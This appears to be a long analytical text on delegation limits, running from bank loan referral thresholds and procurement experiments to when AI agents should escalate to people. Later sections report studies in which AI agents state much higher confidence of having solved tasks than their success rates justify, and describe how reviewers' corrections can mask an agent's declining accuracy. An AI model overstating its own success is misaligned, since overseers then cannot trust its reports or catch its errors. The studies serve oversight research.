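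Montias (1972), in *The Aggregation of Controls and the Autonomy of Subordinates*, showed that, under fairly general conditions, a subordinate has more autonomy when his supervisor sees only totals. He measured autonomy by how close the subordinate can get to his own best outcome while still satisfying the supervisor. In his example, a shoe manufacturer orders a plant to make at least 50,000 pairs in the mix of sizes that sold last quarter. The plant makes 50,000 pairs but ignores the mix. The manufacturer has to accept them because checking the sizes would cost too much and the shops don't complain when good shoes are scarce.

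If a branch reports only that it made 16 small loans totalling $800,000, the bank can't tell whether it lent $50,000 to each of 16 borrowers or $100,000 to each of eight. Montias suggested that a supervisor who has to add things together should combine those he regards as close substitutes. The shoe manufacturer can safely add up different styles in the same size, but not different sizes. By the same reasoning, a bank can combine van loans to plumbers with van loans to bakers, but it should always report lending borrower by borrower.

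Montias also treated inspection as a game. If the two play only once, the supervisor never inspects, because the work is already done and inspecting it would only cost money. The subordinate knows this and does as he likes. If they play repeatedly, the supervisor can gain by sometimes inspecting to influence what the subordinate does later. A bank should therefore announce its audit rate in advance and let a computer pick which loans to audit. Otherwise head office will keep finding that this month's audits aren't worth the trouble.

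The audit rate follows from the payoffs in Montias's game. Suppose splitting a loan is worth G to the manager, an audit that finds a split costs him T, and an audit that finds everything in order earns him a reward R. If the bank audits a share *a* of loans, splitting is worth G − aT to him on average and honesty is worth aR. Splitting doesn't pay if

a > G / (T + R)

If avoiding a referral is worth $200 to the manager, being caught would cost him $4,000 in lost bonus and there is no reward, the bank has to audit more than 5 per cent of loans. If an audit detects a split only half the time, the bank has to audit more than 10 per cent.

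The bank doesn't have to audit van loans at this rate, because if a manager splits a loan of more than $60,000 in two, at least one piece must be larger than $30,000. The branches make about 439 loans a year between $30,000 and $60,000, so checking 5 per cent of them takes 22 audits. If an analyst needs an hour per audit to find out who really received the money, the audits cost about $2,000 a year and pay for themselves by preventing ten splits of $100,000 loans. A manager could still split a $75,000 loan into three, so the bank should occasionally audit smaller loans too.

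These audits deter a manager who splits loans to save himself trouble, but not one who takes bribes. A bribe of 5 per cent on a $100,000 loan is $5,000, so with a penalty of $4,000 he would split the loan even if he were certain to be caught. If he would lose a job worth $50,000 when caught, an audit rate just above 10 per cent would be enough to deter him.

Montias concluded that the penalty should be as large as possible and the reward as small as possible. His advice on rewards assumes that the subordinate chooses the mix of honesty and evasion with the best guaranteed result. A reward then leads him to evade more often, because what he earns when an inspection finds him honest offsets what he loses when one catches him evading. But a manager who compares average payoffs, as in the formula above, has less reason to evade when honesty is rewarded. For him, a $1,000 reward would cut the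 necessary audit rate from 5 to 4 per cent.

### Testing the limit

Once the bank has curbed evasion, it can use its own records to test the limit. Loans of $58,000 and $62,000 should be nearly alike, except that the branch decides the smaller and head office the larger. If losses drop suddenly at $60,000, the drop measures how much better head office decides. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The method suits the bank because the right limit depends on how much better head office decides loans of about that size.

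Bunching spoils this comparison because the manager chooses which side of the limit each loan falls on. Suppose there are 100 loans just below the limit and 100 just above it, all about the same size. Both groups would lose 2 per cent if the branch decided them. Head office reduces the loss on the loans above the limit to 1.5 per cent, so the true difference is 0.5 percentage points.

| What the managers do | Loss just below the limit | Loss just above it | Apparent benefit of head office |
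|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Trim the 20 worst loans, which lose 6% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.2 points |
| Trim the 20 best loans, which lose nothing | 1.7% | 2.0% | −0.3 points |

Head office looks over four times as useful as it is when managers slip bad loans past it, and harmful when they spare their best customers a wait. Palguta notes that earlier studies of purchasing thresholds could use this method properly only for kinds of purchase where officials weren't deliberately keeping contracts below the threshold.

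Assigning loans at random is safer. The bank might let a computer choose whether each application between $30,000 and $120,000 goes to the branch or to head office. That range should apply to the amount the borrower first asks for, which the manager has had no chance to adjust. The computer should choose before the manager visits the borrower, so that the test also measures the effect of any drop in the information he gathers when head office will decide.

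The test is slow because bad loans are rare. Suppose 3 per cent of loans go bad when the branch decides and 2 per cent when head office does. The bank needs about 3,800 loans in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. It makes only about 595 loans a year in that band, so the test would take nearly 13 years. It would also cost around $30,000 a year, because half the loans would be decided in the more expensive place. A bank ten times the size could finish in about 15 months, plus the time it takes for loans to go bad.

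A smaller bank can get a rough answer from the loans its managers already refer. It asks each manager to record what he would have decided, and counts how often head office decides differently. If that happens on one loan in a hundred, and a wrong decision loses half the loan, then the gap on those loans is at most 0.5 per cent, even if head office is right every time. The right limit is therefore at least $60,000. This only works if managers record their honest opinion rather than what they think head office wants to hear, and if they haven't already split the loans they expected head office to refuse.

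### Experiments in giving officials more discretion

Governments make so many purchases that researchers can run tests that would take too long at a bank. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab in Pakistan. Each office has a procurement officer who buys things like paper and cleaning products. Before the officer can pay a supplier, the local branch of the Accountant General, a separate federal agency, has to approve the paperwork. The branch can delay any purchase by repeatedly asking for more documents.

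The experiment assigned 688 offices at random to four groups, and 587 of them took part. One group got more autonomy, one got performance pay, one got both and one got neither. In the groups with more autonomy, each officer received 100,000 rupees, about $1,000, to spend without prior approval, and the Accountant General could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Auditors still checked the cash spending after the end of the year. Performance pay gave the best three quarters of officers a bonus of half a month's to two months' salary.

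Bandiera and colleagues used details of over 21,000 purchases to compare the prices that offices paid for the same goods. Autonomy lowered prices by 9 per cent without lowering quality. Prices were 3 per cent lower with performance pay alone, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Some monitors approved purchases throughout the year, while others left many until an office was about to lose its budget. Autonomy made no difference to prices under prompt monitors but cut them by up to 20 per cent under the slowest. Performance pay, by contrast, lowered prices by 6 per cent under prompt monitors and had no effect when the monitor held up more than about half of purchases, presumably because the officer then had little control over the price.

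Bandiera and colleagues illustrate their model of when monitoring is worthwhile with an honest, competent officer who pays 100 for something when acting alone and a corrupt or lazy one who pays 123. A good monitor lowers the bad officer's price to 113. A bad monitor raises the good officer's price to 135 and the bad officer's to 138, because of added graft or delay. If half the officers are bad, they pay 111.5 on average when left alone. Monitoring lowers that average only if fewer than one monitor in six is bad, so the monitors must be more honest than the officers they check.

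This is strong evidence that prior approval can cost more than it saves. It doesn't show what a higher limit would do by itself, because the experiment changed the list of documents at the same time as it gave out the cash. The goods were also cheap and standard, so the Accountant General had little expertise to add. The result is therefore more relevant to a bank whose analysts mainly cause delay than to one whose analysts often spot bad loans. In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, the researchers recommended combining more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

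Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, studied the threshold up to which American federal agencies can buy through a simplified procedure. Purchases above it must follow a much longer set of rules. In the 2011 fiscal year the government raised the threshold from $100,000 to $150,000. Carril used contracts from 2006 to 2016 to estimate how many contracts of each size there would have been if it had stayed at $100,000.

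He found heavy bunching, but several checks suggested that officials were buying less to stay under the threshold, or giving up on some purchases altogether, rather than splitting contracts. Raising the threshold produced more than 4,000 extra contracts a year and $546 million of extra spending, about 9 per cent of spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000. A bank that raises its limit may similarly attract borrowers who had been put off by the wait, giving its branches more work than last year's loans suggest.

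Contracts under the stricter rules also had more delays, cost overruns and cancellations. Bunching makes this comparison less reliable, as in the bank example, though Carril argues that it can't explain most of the difference. He then fitted a model in which some officials serve the government's interests and others waste money. He estimated that the strict rules cost the parties an average of $12,800 per contract, and that the first group of officials handles over 82 per cent of purchases. The best threshold in the model was $345,000.

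That figure is less certain than the rest because it depends on how the model divides officials into two types. It also counts only what agencies gain, because the data don't measure how much citizens value what the agencies buy. As a rough comparison, the basic formula for a delegation limit gives $345,000 if the extra cost is $12,800 and the quality gap is 3.7 per cent. The gap would have to be 12.8 per cent to justify the old $100,000 threshold.

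The American and Czech studies found similar spikes with different causes. Czech officials seem to have used their discretion partly to favour firms with hidden owners, while most American officials seem to have been avoiding paperwork. Raising the limit makes sense in the American case but could do harm in the Czech one. The bank lending studies are consistent with this, since an extra layer of approval helped only where bribery was common.

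### Raising the limit after a clean record

A bank may want to raise the limit for a manager who has made no mistakes. How much a clean record shows depends on its length. If the manager's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

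If a manager handles n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The failure rate could therefore still be 10 per cent after 30 clean cases, or 1 per cent after 300. To show with the same confidence that a manager fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the bank needs 3,000 clean cases. If one case fails, the bank needs about 4,700 cases in total.

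A branch needs a longer record before it decides larger loans. Suppose a failure is a bad loan that head office would have refused, and that it loses half the money. The branch should decide a loan of size x if its failure rate times x/2 is less than the $300 a referral costs, so the failure rate has to be below 600/x. Showing that the rate is that low takes x/200 clean loans.

| Loan size | Failure rate must be below | Clean loans needed | Loans this large or larger each year | Years needed |
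|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1% | 300 | 241 | 1.2 |
| $120,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 85 | 7 |
| $400,000 | 0.15% | 2,000 | 14 | 143 |

The figures in years are for the whole bank, so a single branch would take far longer. As loans get larger, the bank needs more evidence but gets less.

The 3/n figure is a ceiling, and the bank's best estimate of the failure rate is lower. If the bank first thought every failure rate was equally likely, its average estimate after 300 clean loans would be one in 302, or 0.33 per cent. With that rate, the basic formula gives a limit of about $181,000. But that limit only makes sense if the larger loans are like the ones in the record.

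A good record on small loans is usually weak evidence of how a manager will handle large ones. Three thousand van loans repaid on time show that he can judge whether a baker will keep up the payments, but they are little evidence that he can value a half-built warehouse. His motives may also change with the size of the loan. If he hopes one day to lend a friend $400,000, he has good reason to be careful with van loans until the bank trusts him with more. The 3,000 loans may not be independent, either. If he made them all in one town during a boom, they may go bad together in the next recession.

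A bank with many managers also has to allow for luck. A careless manager whose loans fail once in 100 times still has about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 loans without a failure. If the bank has twenty such managers and raises the limit of anyone with 300 clean loans, it will raise the limit of one of them on average.

Raising the limit in steps is therefore better. The bank might go from $60,000 to $75,000 and keep sending head office a random tenth of the loans between those amounts. It could then compare the results of those loans with the results of the ones decided locally before deciding whether to raise the limit further.

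### When corrections hide a decline

An agent's record can also look clean because someone else has been correcting the agent's mistakes. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this masking. The paper is about AI systems in which one program produces work and another program or a person corrects it, but the same arithmetic applies to a branch and its head office.

If the agent is right a share r of the time, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share of final decisions that are right is

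r + (1 − r)c

In Azevedo's example, the agent is correct 66.7 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors. The final output is then 90 per cent correct, so anyone who judges the agent by that output overestimates its accuracy by 35 per cent.

Masking also hides changes in the agent's accuracy, because the accuracy of the final output falls by much less. Suppose a bank manager's recommendations are right 95 per cent of the time and analysts catch 80 per cent of his mistakes, so that 99 per cent of final decisions are right. If his accuracy falls to 85 per cent, 97 per cent of final decisions will still be right. Raising his limit because of that record would remove the analysts' review from more of his decisions after his error rate had tripled.

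The reviewers may also run out of time. Azevedo calculates the share of an agent's output they have to check to reach a quality target. If the target is 80 per cent correct and reviewers catch 65 per cent of errors, they have to check 62 per cent of the work of an agent that is right two thirds of the time, and 85 per cent if the agent is right only 55 per cent of the time.

Azevedo tested his wider theory only on simulations and a partly reconstructed workflow, but masking follows from simple arithmetic. The remedy is to judge the agent by its work before correction. A bank would keep the manager's original recommendation on file and count every loan that head office rightly corrected as one of his failures. It also has to check some of the uncorrected loans, because the analysts miss mistakes too.

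### Resetting for inflation and volume

A limit fixed in money terms becomes tighter over time, even if neither the branch nor head office changes. If wages and loan sizes both rise by 3 per cent a year, after ten years the extra cost of a referral is $403 instead of $300, and the best limit is about $80,600. A bank that kept the limit at $60,000 would refer about 375 loans a year instead of 241. The American purchasing threshold that Carril studied started at $100,000 under a 1994 law and stayed there until the 2011 fiscal year.

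If wages and loan sizes rise at different rates, the bank should adjust the limit in line with wages, because they determine the cost of a referral. The bank should change the limit in response to growth in the number of loans only if central hours are fixed. In that case, it can rank its recent loans again each quarter.

Small corrections aren't worth making, because cost changes little near the best limit and after every change the bank has to tell the branches and check again for bunching. A yearly review is probably enough, and the bank should change the limit only when the calculated figure has moved by a quarter or more. It should review the limit sooner if it changes how it pays its managers, since that can widen the quality gap within months.

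## When an AI agent should ask before acting

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent that orders supplies, pays invoices and tidies files for the office manager. Here the manager is head office, the agent is the branch, each action is a case and each question to the manager is a referral. If a question takes three minutes of the manager's time at $60 an hour, asking costs $3. The agent's own time costs almost nothing, so a central decision costs about $3 more than a local one.

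The basic formula works unchanged for payments. If the agent gets one payment in a hundred wrong that the manager would have got right, and the firm loses the whole sum each time, the quality gap is 1 per cent. The limit is then $3 / 0.01, or $300.

### Giving an action a size

Most of the agent's actions don't come with an amount. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests describing a task by features such as its criticality (how bad a failure would be), its reversibility and its verifiability (how easily someone can check the result). It would put stricter controls on making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the firm than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry.

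Criticality and reversibility together determine the possible loss, which is what the firm would lose from a mistake or spend to correct it. The manager can use that figure in the confidence threshold derived for the bank. If the manager is always right, the agent should ask if its own probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking / possible loss).

| Action | Possible loss | Confidence needed to act without asking |
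|---|---|---|
| Draft an email that the manager will read before sending | $1 | None |
| Delete a folder that has a backup | $12 | 75% |
| Email a price to a customer | $300 | 99% |
| Delete a folder that has no backup | $3,000 | 99.9% |

A firm has to estimate these losses, but it can do so once for each kind of action. If a quick test afterwards would reveal a mistake before it did any harm, the firm can let the agent act without asking and then run the test.

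An agent also handles many more cases than a branch does. If it takes 1,000 actions a week, asking about all of them would take 50 hours of the manager's time. If the manager can spare only five hours, the agent can ask 100 questions, and the price of each must include the shadow price of the manager's time. If the hundredth most useful question would save the firm $8, the agent should treat every question as costing $8, which raises the payment limit from $300 to $800.

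One advantage of high volume is that evidence builds up quickly. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions takes about 3,000 actions without a failure. That is three weeks' work for the agent, whereas a bank might wait years for as much evidence. But the actions have to be of the same kind, and failures have to come to light soon. The record also loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, since the firm then has a different agent.

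A more awkward difference from the bank is that the agent often decides for itself whether a case is over the limit. A branch manager can read the size of a loan off the application, but an agent that has to ask whenever it is less than 99 per cent sure must work out how sure it is before it can apply the rule.

### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested both abilities in eight language models, two each from Qwen, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The models had to predict decisions that people had already made: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved an application, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. (A fifth task, on ethical dilemmas for a self-driving car, served as a side check. The six models that took it escalated at least two thirds of the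 cases.)

In most runs the prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

The right threshold in this set-up is 1 − (labour cost / error cost), which is the same as the bank's threshold when the reviewer is always right. If escalating costs $3 and a wrong decision costs $12, the threshold is 75 per cent. If the hint implies that the model is right 70 per cent of the time, acting costs 30 per cent of $12, or $3.60 on average, so the model should escalate. At 80 per cent, acting costs $2.40 on average, so it should act.

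For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to its behaviour and found the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be to justify that threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
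| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite cost |

The prompts in this test gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a firm that installed one of these models without instructions would get the model's own threshold. If an error costs $12 and asking costs $3, GPT-5-mini would tend to act at 55 per cent accuracy, which would cost the firm $5.40 on average. Llama 4 Maverick would tend to ask at 90 per cent accuracy, so the firm would pay $3 to avoid an expected loss of $1.20.

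Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The thresholds of the two Qwen models differ by 25 percentage points and those of the two GPT-5 models by 38, so a firm that upgrades to a larger model from the same developer should test again. Most of the eight models are small or fairly old, and the figures will become outdated, but there is no obvious reason why newer models would all have the threshold that suits a given firm.

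DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the 75 per cent threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, gave them more room to reason before answering, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Help given | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
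| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. With more reasoning, its predictions improved, but it escalated less, so it too often acted when it should have asked. Even with both changes, it made the wrong choice about one time in five.

Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, including on the film task, which they had left out of the training.

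That result depends on the hint. Without it, the trained model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up a figure for its accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. It chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time across all the cost ratios, but only 48 to 68 per cent of the time when an error cost four times as much as asking, where the threshold is close to the made-up figures. The training taught the model to apply the rule but did not give it a good estimate of its own accuracy.

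The tests may also overstate how useful asking is. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person had done, so that person was right by definition. A model that refused a borrower whom the lender had approved was scored as wrong even if the borrower later defaulted.

### Deciding again at every step

A bank manager usually decides once whether to refer a loan, but an AI agent works through a task in many steps, and it may become clear halfway that the task is going badly. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out when a cheap model should stop and hand over to a stronger, more expensive one.

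The cheap model keeps a running estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L, handing over costs γ, each further step costs κ, and the stronger model is right with probability q. At step t of T, handing over now is better than finishing the job if the estimate is below

q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The first two terms are the bank's confidence threshold. The last term accounts for the remaining steps the agent avoids by handing over, so it shrinks to zero as the work proceeds.

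Shaikh's simulation sets costs in the proportion of $100 for a wrong answer, $15 for handing over to the stronger model and 20 cents for each of 40 steps. The stronger model is right 90 per cent of the time. With these figures, the threshold falls from 82.8 per cent at the first step to 75 per cent at the last. The cheap model is right only 60 per cent of the time, so a rule based on this threshold hands over most tasks almost at once.

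That is too early, because the formula ignores the option of taking one more step and then deciding. On average, new evidence leaves the estimate where it was, but it may move the estimate far enough to change the decision. Here another step costs 20 cents and may show that the $15 isn't necessary. Shaikh calculated the best rule by working backwards from the last step. Its threshold rose from 2 per cent at the start to 8 per cent near the end, then jumped to 75 per cent at the final step, when no more evidence could arrive.

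The pattern depends on the cost of a step. At $2 a step instead of 20 cents, the best threshold is close to 100 per cent for the first half of the task, falls to about 20 per cent near step 37 and rises to 30 per cent by step 39. Handing over early saves many expensive steps, but few remain later in the task, so waiting for evidence then makes more sense.

| Rule in the simulation | Right answers | Computing cost per task | Share handed over |
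|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 60.1% | $8.00 | 0% |
| Strong model only | 90.1% | $15.00 | 100% |
| Formula above | 93.4% | $12.90 | 68% |
| Best rule | 96.0% | $11.10 | 40% |

The best rule appears to outperform the strong model, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this. The simulation assumes that the strong model does equally well on every task, but in reality the tasks a cheap model fails are often hard for a strong one too.

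In a test with real models, Shaikh gave 257 short programming tasks to a small Qwen model and a larger one. The small model solved 62.3 per cent and the larger one 80.9 per cent. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so even perfect handovers from the small model to the larger one could not have raised the total above 83.3 per cent.

A rule that could hand a task to the larger model partway through the small model's answer solved 74.7 per cent of the tasks. It handed over 37 per cent of them, on average 29 per cent of the way through the answer. A rule that waited for the small model to finish before deciding solved roughly the same share but generated about 43 per cent more text. The saving in money would be smaller, because Shaikh counted words from both models equally and the text saved was the small model's, which costs less per word. The test used one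 pair of models and one run. It also kept the threshold constant throughout each task, so it provides little evidence about the value of changing the threshold partway through.

The model assumes that continuing can waste only computing time. That is reasonable when an agent is writing a program that nobody will run until it is finished. But if an agent deletes a folder with no backup at step 12, finding out at step 40 that this was a mistake would be too late, so the agent needs the ordinary threshold for step 12.

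### Several agents and one person

An agent may also have to stop because it lacks a fact, such as the latest delivery date the manager will accept. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person with several agents, each missing one fact. In each period an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. An agent that finds the fact while waiting withdraws its question.

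Every failed search makes it less likely that the fact is in the records at all. Let r be the probability that it is there, and z the probability that one search finds it if so. After k failures, the next search succeeds with probability

r·z(1 − z)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − z)ᵏ)

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, r is 60 per cent and z is 50 per cent. In dollars, a search costs 10 cents, an answer takes $1 of the person's time, and each period of delay costs $1. The person is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. If an agent has already asked, a successful search therefore saves $3.

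| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | $0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | $0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | $0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | $0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | $0.07 |

How long the agent should search before asking depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If an interruption costs $1.50 or less, the agent should ask at once. At $3 it should ask after one failed search, and at $8 after three. While it waits for an answer, it should keep searching until five searches have failed.

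An agent can have more reason to ask immediately when it has other work to do. If it has nothing else to do, it loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well search the records first. But if it still has to add up the suppliers' delivery costs, it can ask immediately and do the sums while it waits, because searching first would delay them. In an example where the records hold the answer half the time, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

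Letting agents withdraw their questions can also lower the total cost while making a human answer more likely. In the same example, the cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55, and the chance of a human answer again rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A firm that judged its agents by how rarely they asked would make the wrong choice in both cases.

The order in which the person should answer questions depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose the person is always available, and a single search shows whether the records hold the answer to a question. Question A holds up work worth $4 a period, and there is a 75 per cent chance that its answer is in the records. Question B holds up work worth $1 a period, and the chance is 10 per cent. Question C holds up work worth 50 cents a period, and only the person can answer it.

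| Questions waiting | Cost if the person answers A first | Cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $6.10 | $6.14 |
| A, B and C | $7.65 | $7.36 |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C arrives too, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search. The agent will find the answer three times out of four, leaving the person free for C, whereas answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. Because C changes whether A or B should come first, no score calculated for each question separately can give the right order in both cases.

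Calculating the exact best order is impractical with more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. For each pair of tasks, they calculate how much more the two cost when they share one person than when each has its own. Suppose only the person can resolve two tasks, and delay costs $4 a period for one and $1 a period for the other. If the person is available half the time, the $1 task waits two extra periods, which adds $2. The policy adds these extra costs to the cost of each task alone and picks the action with the lowest estimated total.

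In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average, and within 1.87 per cent at worst. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31 per cent lower than asking in random order and 29 per cent lower than searching once and then asking.

Most of that gain comes from choosing sensibly, task by task, between searching and asking. A version without the pairwise prices, in which each agent ignored the others, cost only about 1 per cent more. The prices matter more when many tasks compete for the person's attention. In separate simulations, they saved 2.3 per cent with four tasks and 12.1 per cent with 48. They can also do harm if the inputs are wrong. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the version without prices did better.

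Wang and colleagues also ran the policy with real agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to choose suppliers. When a person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise prices saved 11 per cent on average, though the saving varied widely over only ten runs. The agents made no mistakes. They recognised every document that contained the missing requirement and rejected all 276 bundles that didn't, so the experiment tested only timing. The paper's model likewise assumes that an agent always knows what it is missing and never acts on a guess.

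### What a few points of overconfidence cost

All these rules depend on accurate probabilities. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by three percentage points will act even when its true chance is three points below the threshold. The table shows the cost of this error for one such action, assuming that asking costs $3 and the manager is always right.

| Possible loss | Right threshold | True chance at which the agent acts | Expected loss from acting | Cost of not asking |
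|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 75% | 72% | $3.36 | $0.36 |
| $300 | 99% | 96% | $12 | $9 |
| $3,000 | 99.9% | 96.9% | $93 | $90 |
| $30,000 | 99.99% | 96.99% | $903 | $900 |

The last column is 3 per cent of the possible loss. Shaikh proved a general version of this result for agents that can hand over to a stronger model. With the threshold set where acting and handing over have the same expected loss, the extra loss is at most the loss from a wrong answer multiplied by the average error in the agent's confidence.

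Suppose each of the agent's 1,000 actions in a week could lose the firm $3,000. The agent has a 99.95 per cent chance of being right on 900 of them and a 97 per cent chance on the other 100. If its confidence matches those chances, it asks about the 100, and the expected cost is $1,650, including $300 for the questions and $1,350 in losses from the other 900. If it is as confident about the 100 as about the rest, it asks nothing, and the expected loss is $10,350. Asking about every action would cost $3,000, so a manager with 50 hours to spare would do better to ignore the overconfident agent's confidence and have it ask every time. If each action could lose only $12, the same overconfidence would cost nothing, because 97 per cent is far above the threshold for acting without asking.

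A capable agent can still do a great deal of damage, because it doesn't refer the cases it gets wrong without knowing it. In Shaikh's simulation, making 30 per cent of the cheap model's failures look like successes led it to ask for help less often and reduced the share of right answers from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent.

### How well agents know their chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents how likely it was that they had solved each of 100 difficult software tasks. For each model, one copy wrote the program, and another reviewed it and estimated the probability that it solved the task.

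| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These are errors of 34 to 55 percentage points, far more than the three points in the example. Developers have since released stronger models, and an agent that succeeds more often has less room to be overconfident. But the agents were also bad at telling their successes from their failures, and a higher success rate would not by itself fix that. In pairs of one success and one failure, the reviewing copy gave the success the higher probability 51 to 58 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent.

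A firm can correct an agent that is too confident by a steady amount. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment cut the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's stated and actual chances of success from 42 percentage points to 1. But the adjustment doesn't improve the agent's ranking of tasks by chance of success. An agent that gives itself about a 35 per cent chance on nearly every task may be accurate on average, but its estimates don't help the manager choose which tasks to check.

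Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs cut the average gap for Claude from 37 to 24 points. Claude also became somewhat better at picking out its failures, although with 100 tasks this could be chance. For GPT, the instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount, which the statistical adjustment does better. Looking for bugs also raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents a task.

Doubts that arose partway through a task were of little use in predicting failure. Claude's confidence fell during 97 per cent of the tasks, by an average of 46 percentage points on those it went on to solve and 38 on those it failed. In Shaikh's test, the small model's estimate got better at separating successes from failures as the model wrote, which seems to conflict with this result. But Shaikh calculated the estimate from the probabilities the model gave to each word, using a formula fitted to tasks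 with known results, rather than asking the model how it was doing. The estimate may also have reflected how hard the tasks were rather than whether an attempt was going wrong.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model on simulated household tasks, rewarding it when the confidence it stated at each step matched the eventual result. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This kind of training should therefore help an agent more in deciding whether to ask before it starts than in deciding whether to hand over partway through.

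The kind of task also matters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence in its own accuracy from how often it escalated with and without the hint. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average, GPT-5-mini's confidence was 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent. But its confidence was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments, so a single correction for the whole agent would have left both errors in place.

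*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search, which return a mix of good and bad evidence, systematically make agents overconfident. This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' policy, in which an agent stops asking once a search seems to have succeeded, because the agent may be more confident but still wrong.

The office manager should therefore estimate the agent's chance of success from its record on each kind of action rather than from the confidence it states. Where there is no record, or the possible loss is so large that no record could be long enough, the firm can require the agent to ask every time. For example, a rule that the agent must always ask before deleting a folder with no backup doesn't require an estimate of confidence.

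### When copies make the same mistake

A firm might hope to avoid some questions by having a second agent check the first. That works well only if the second agent makes different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave copies of a small Llama model the same two-choice questions and found a correlation of about 0.70 between their errors. (A correlation of zero would mean that one copy's mistakes gave no clue to another's, and 1 that they always erred together.) The number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth is

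N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are worth about 1.4, and however many a firm adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.70, which is also about 1.4. In Begin and colleagues' tests, groups of 5 to 40 copies were no more accurate than one copy alone.

By the same figures, a second opinion from a copy catches few of an agent's mistakes. If each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of cases, so the second catches 90 per cent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.70, both are wrong on 7.3 per cent of cases and the second catches only 27 per cent. Models from different developers had an average correlation of about 0.40, at which the second would catch 54 per cent.

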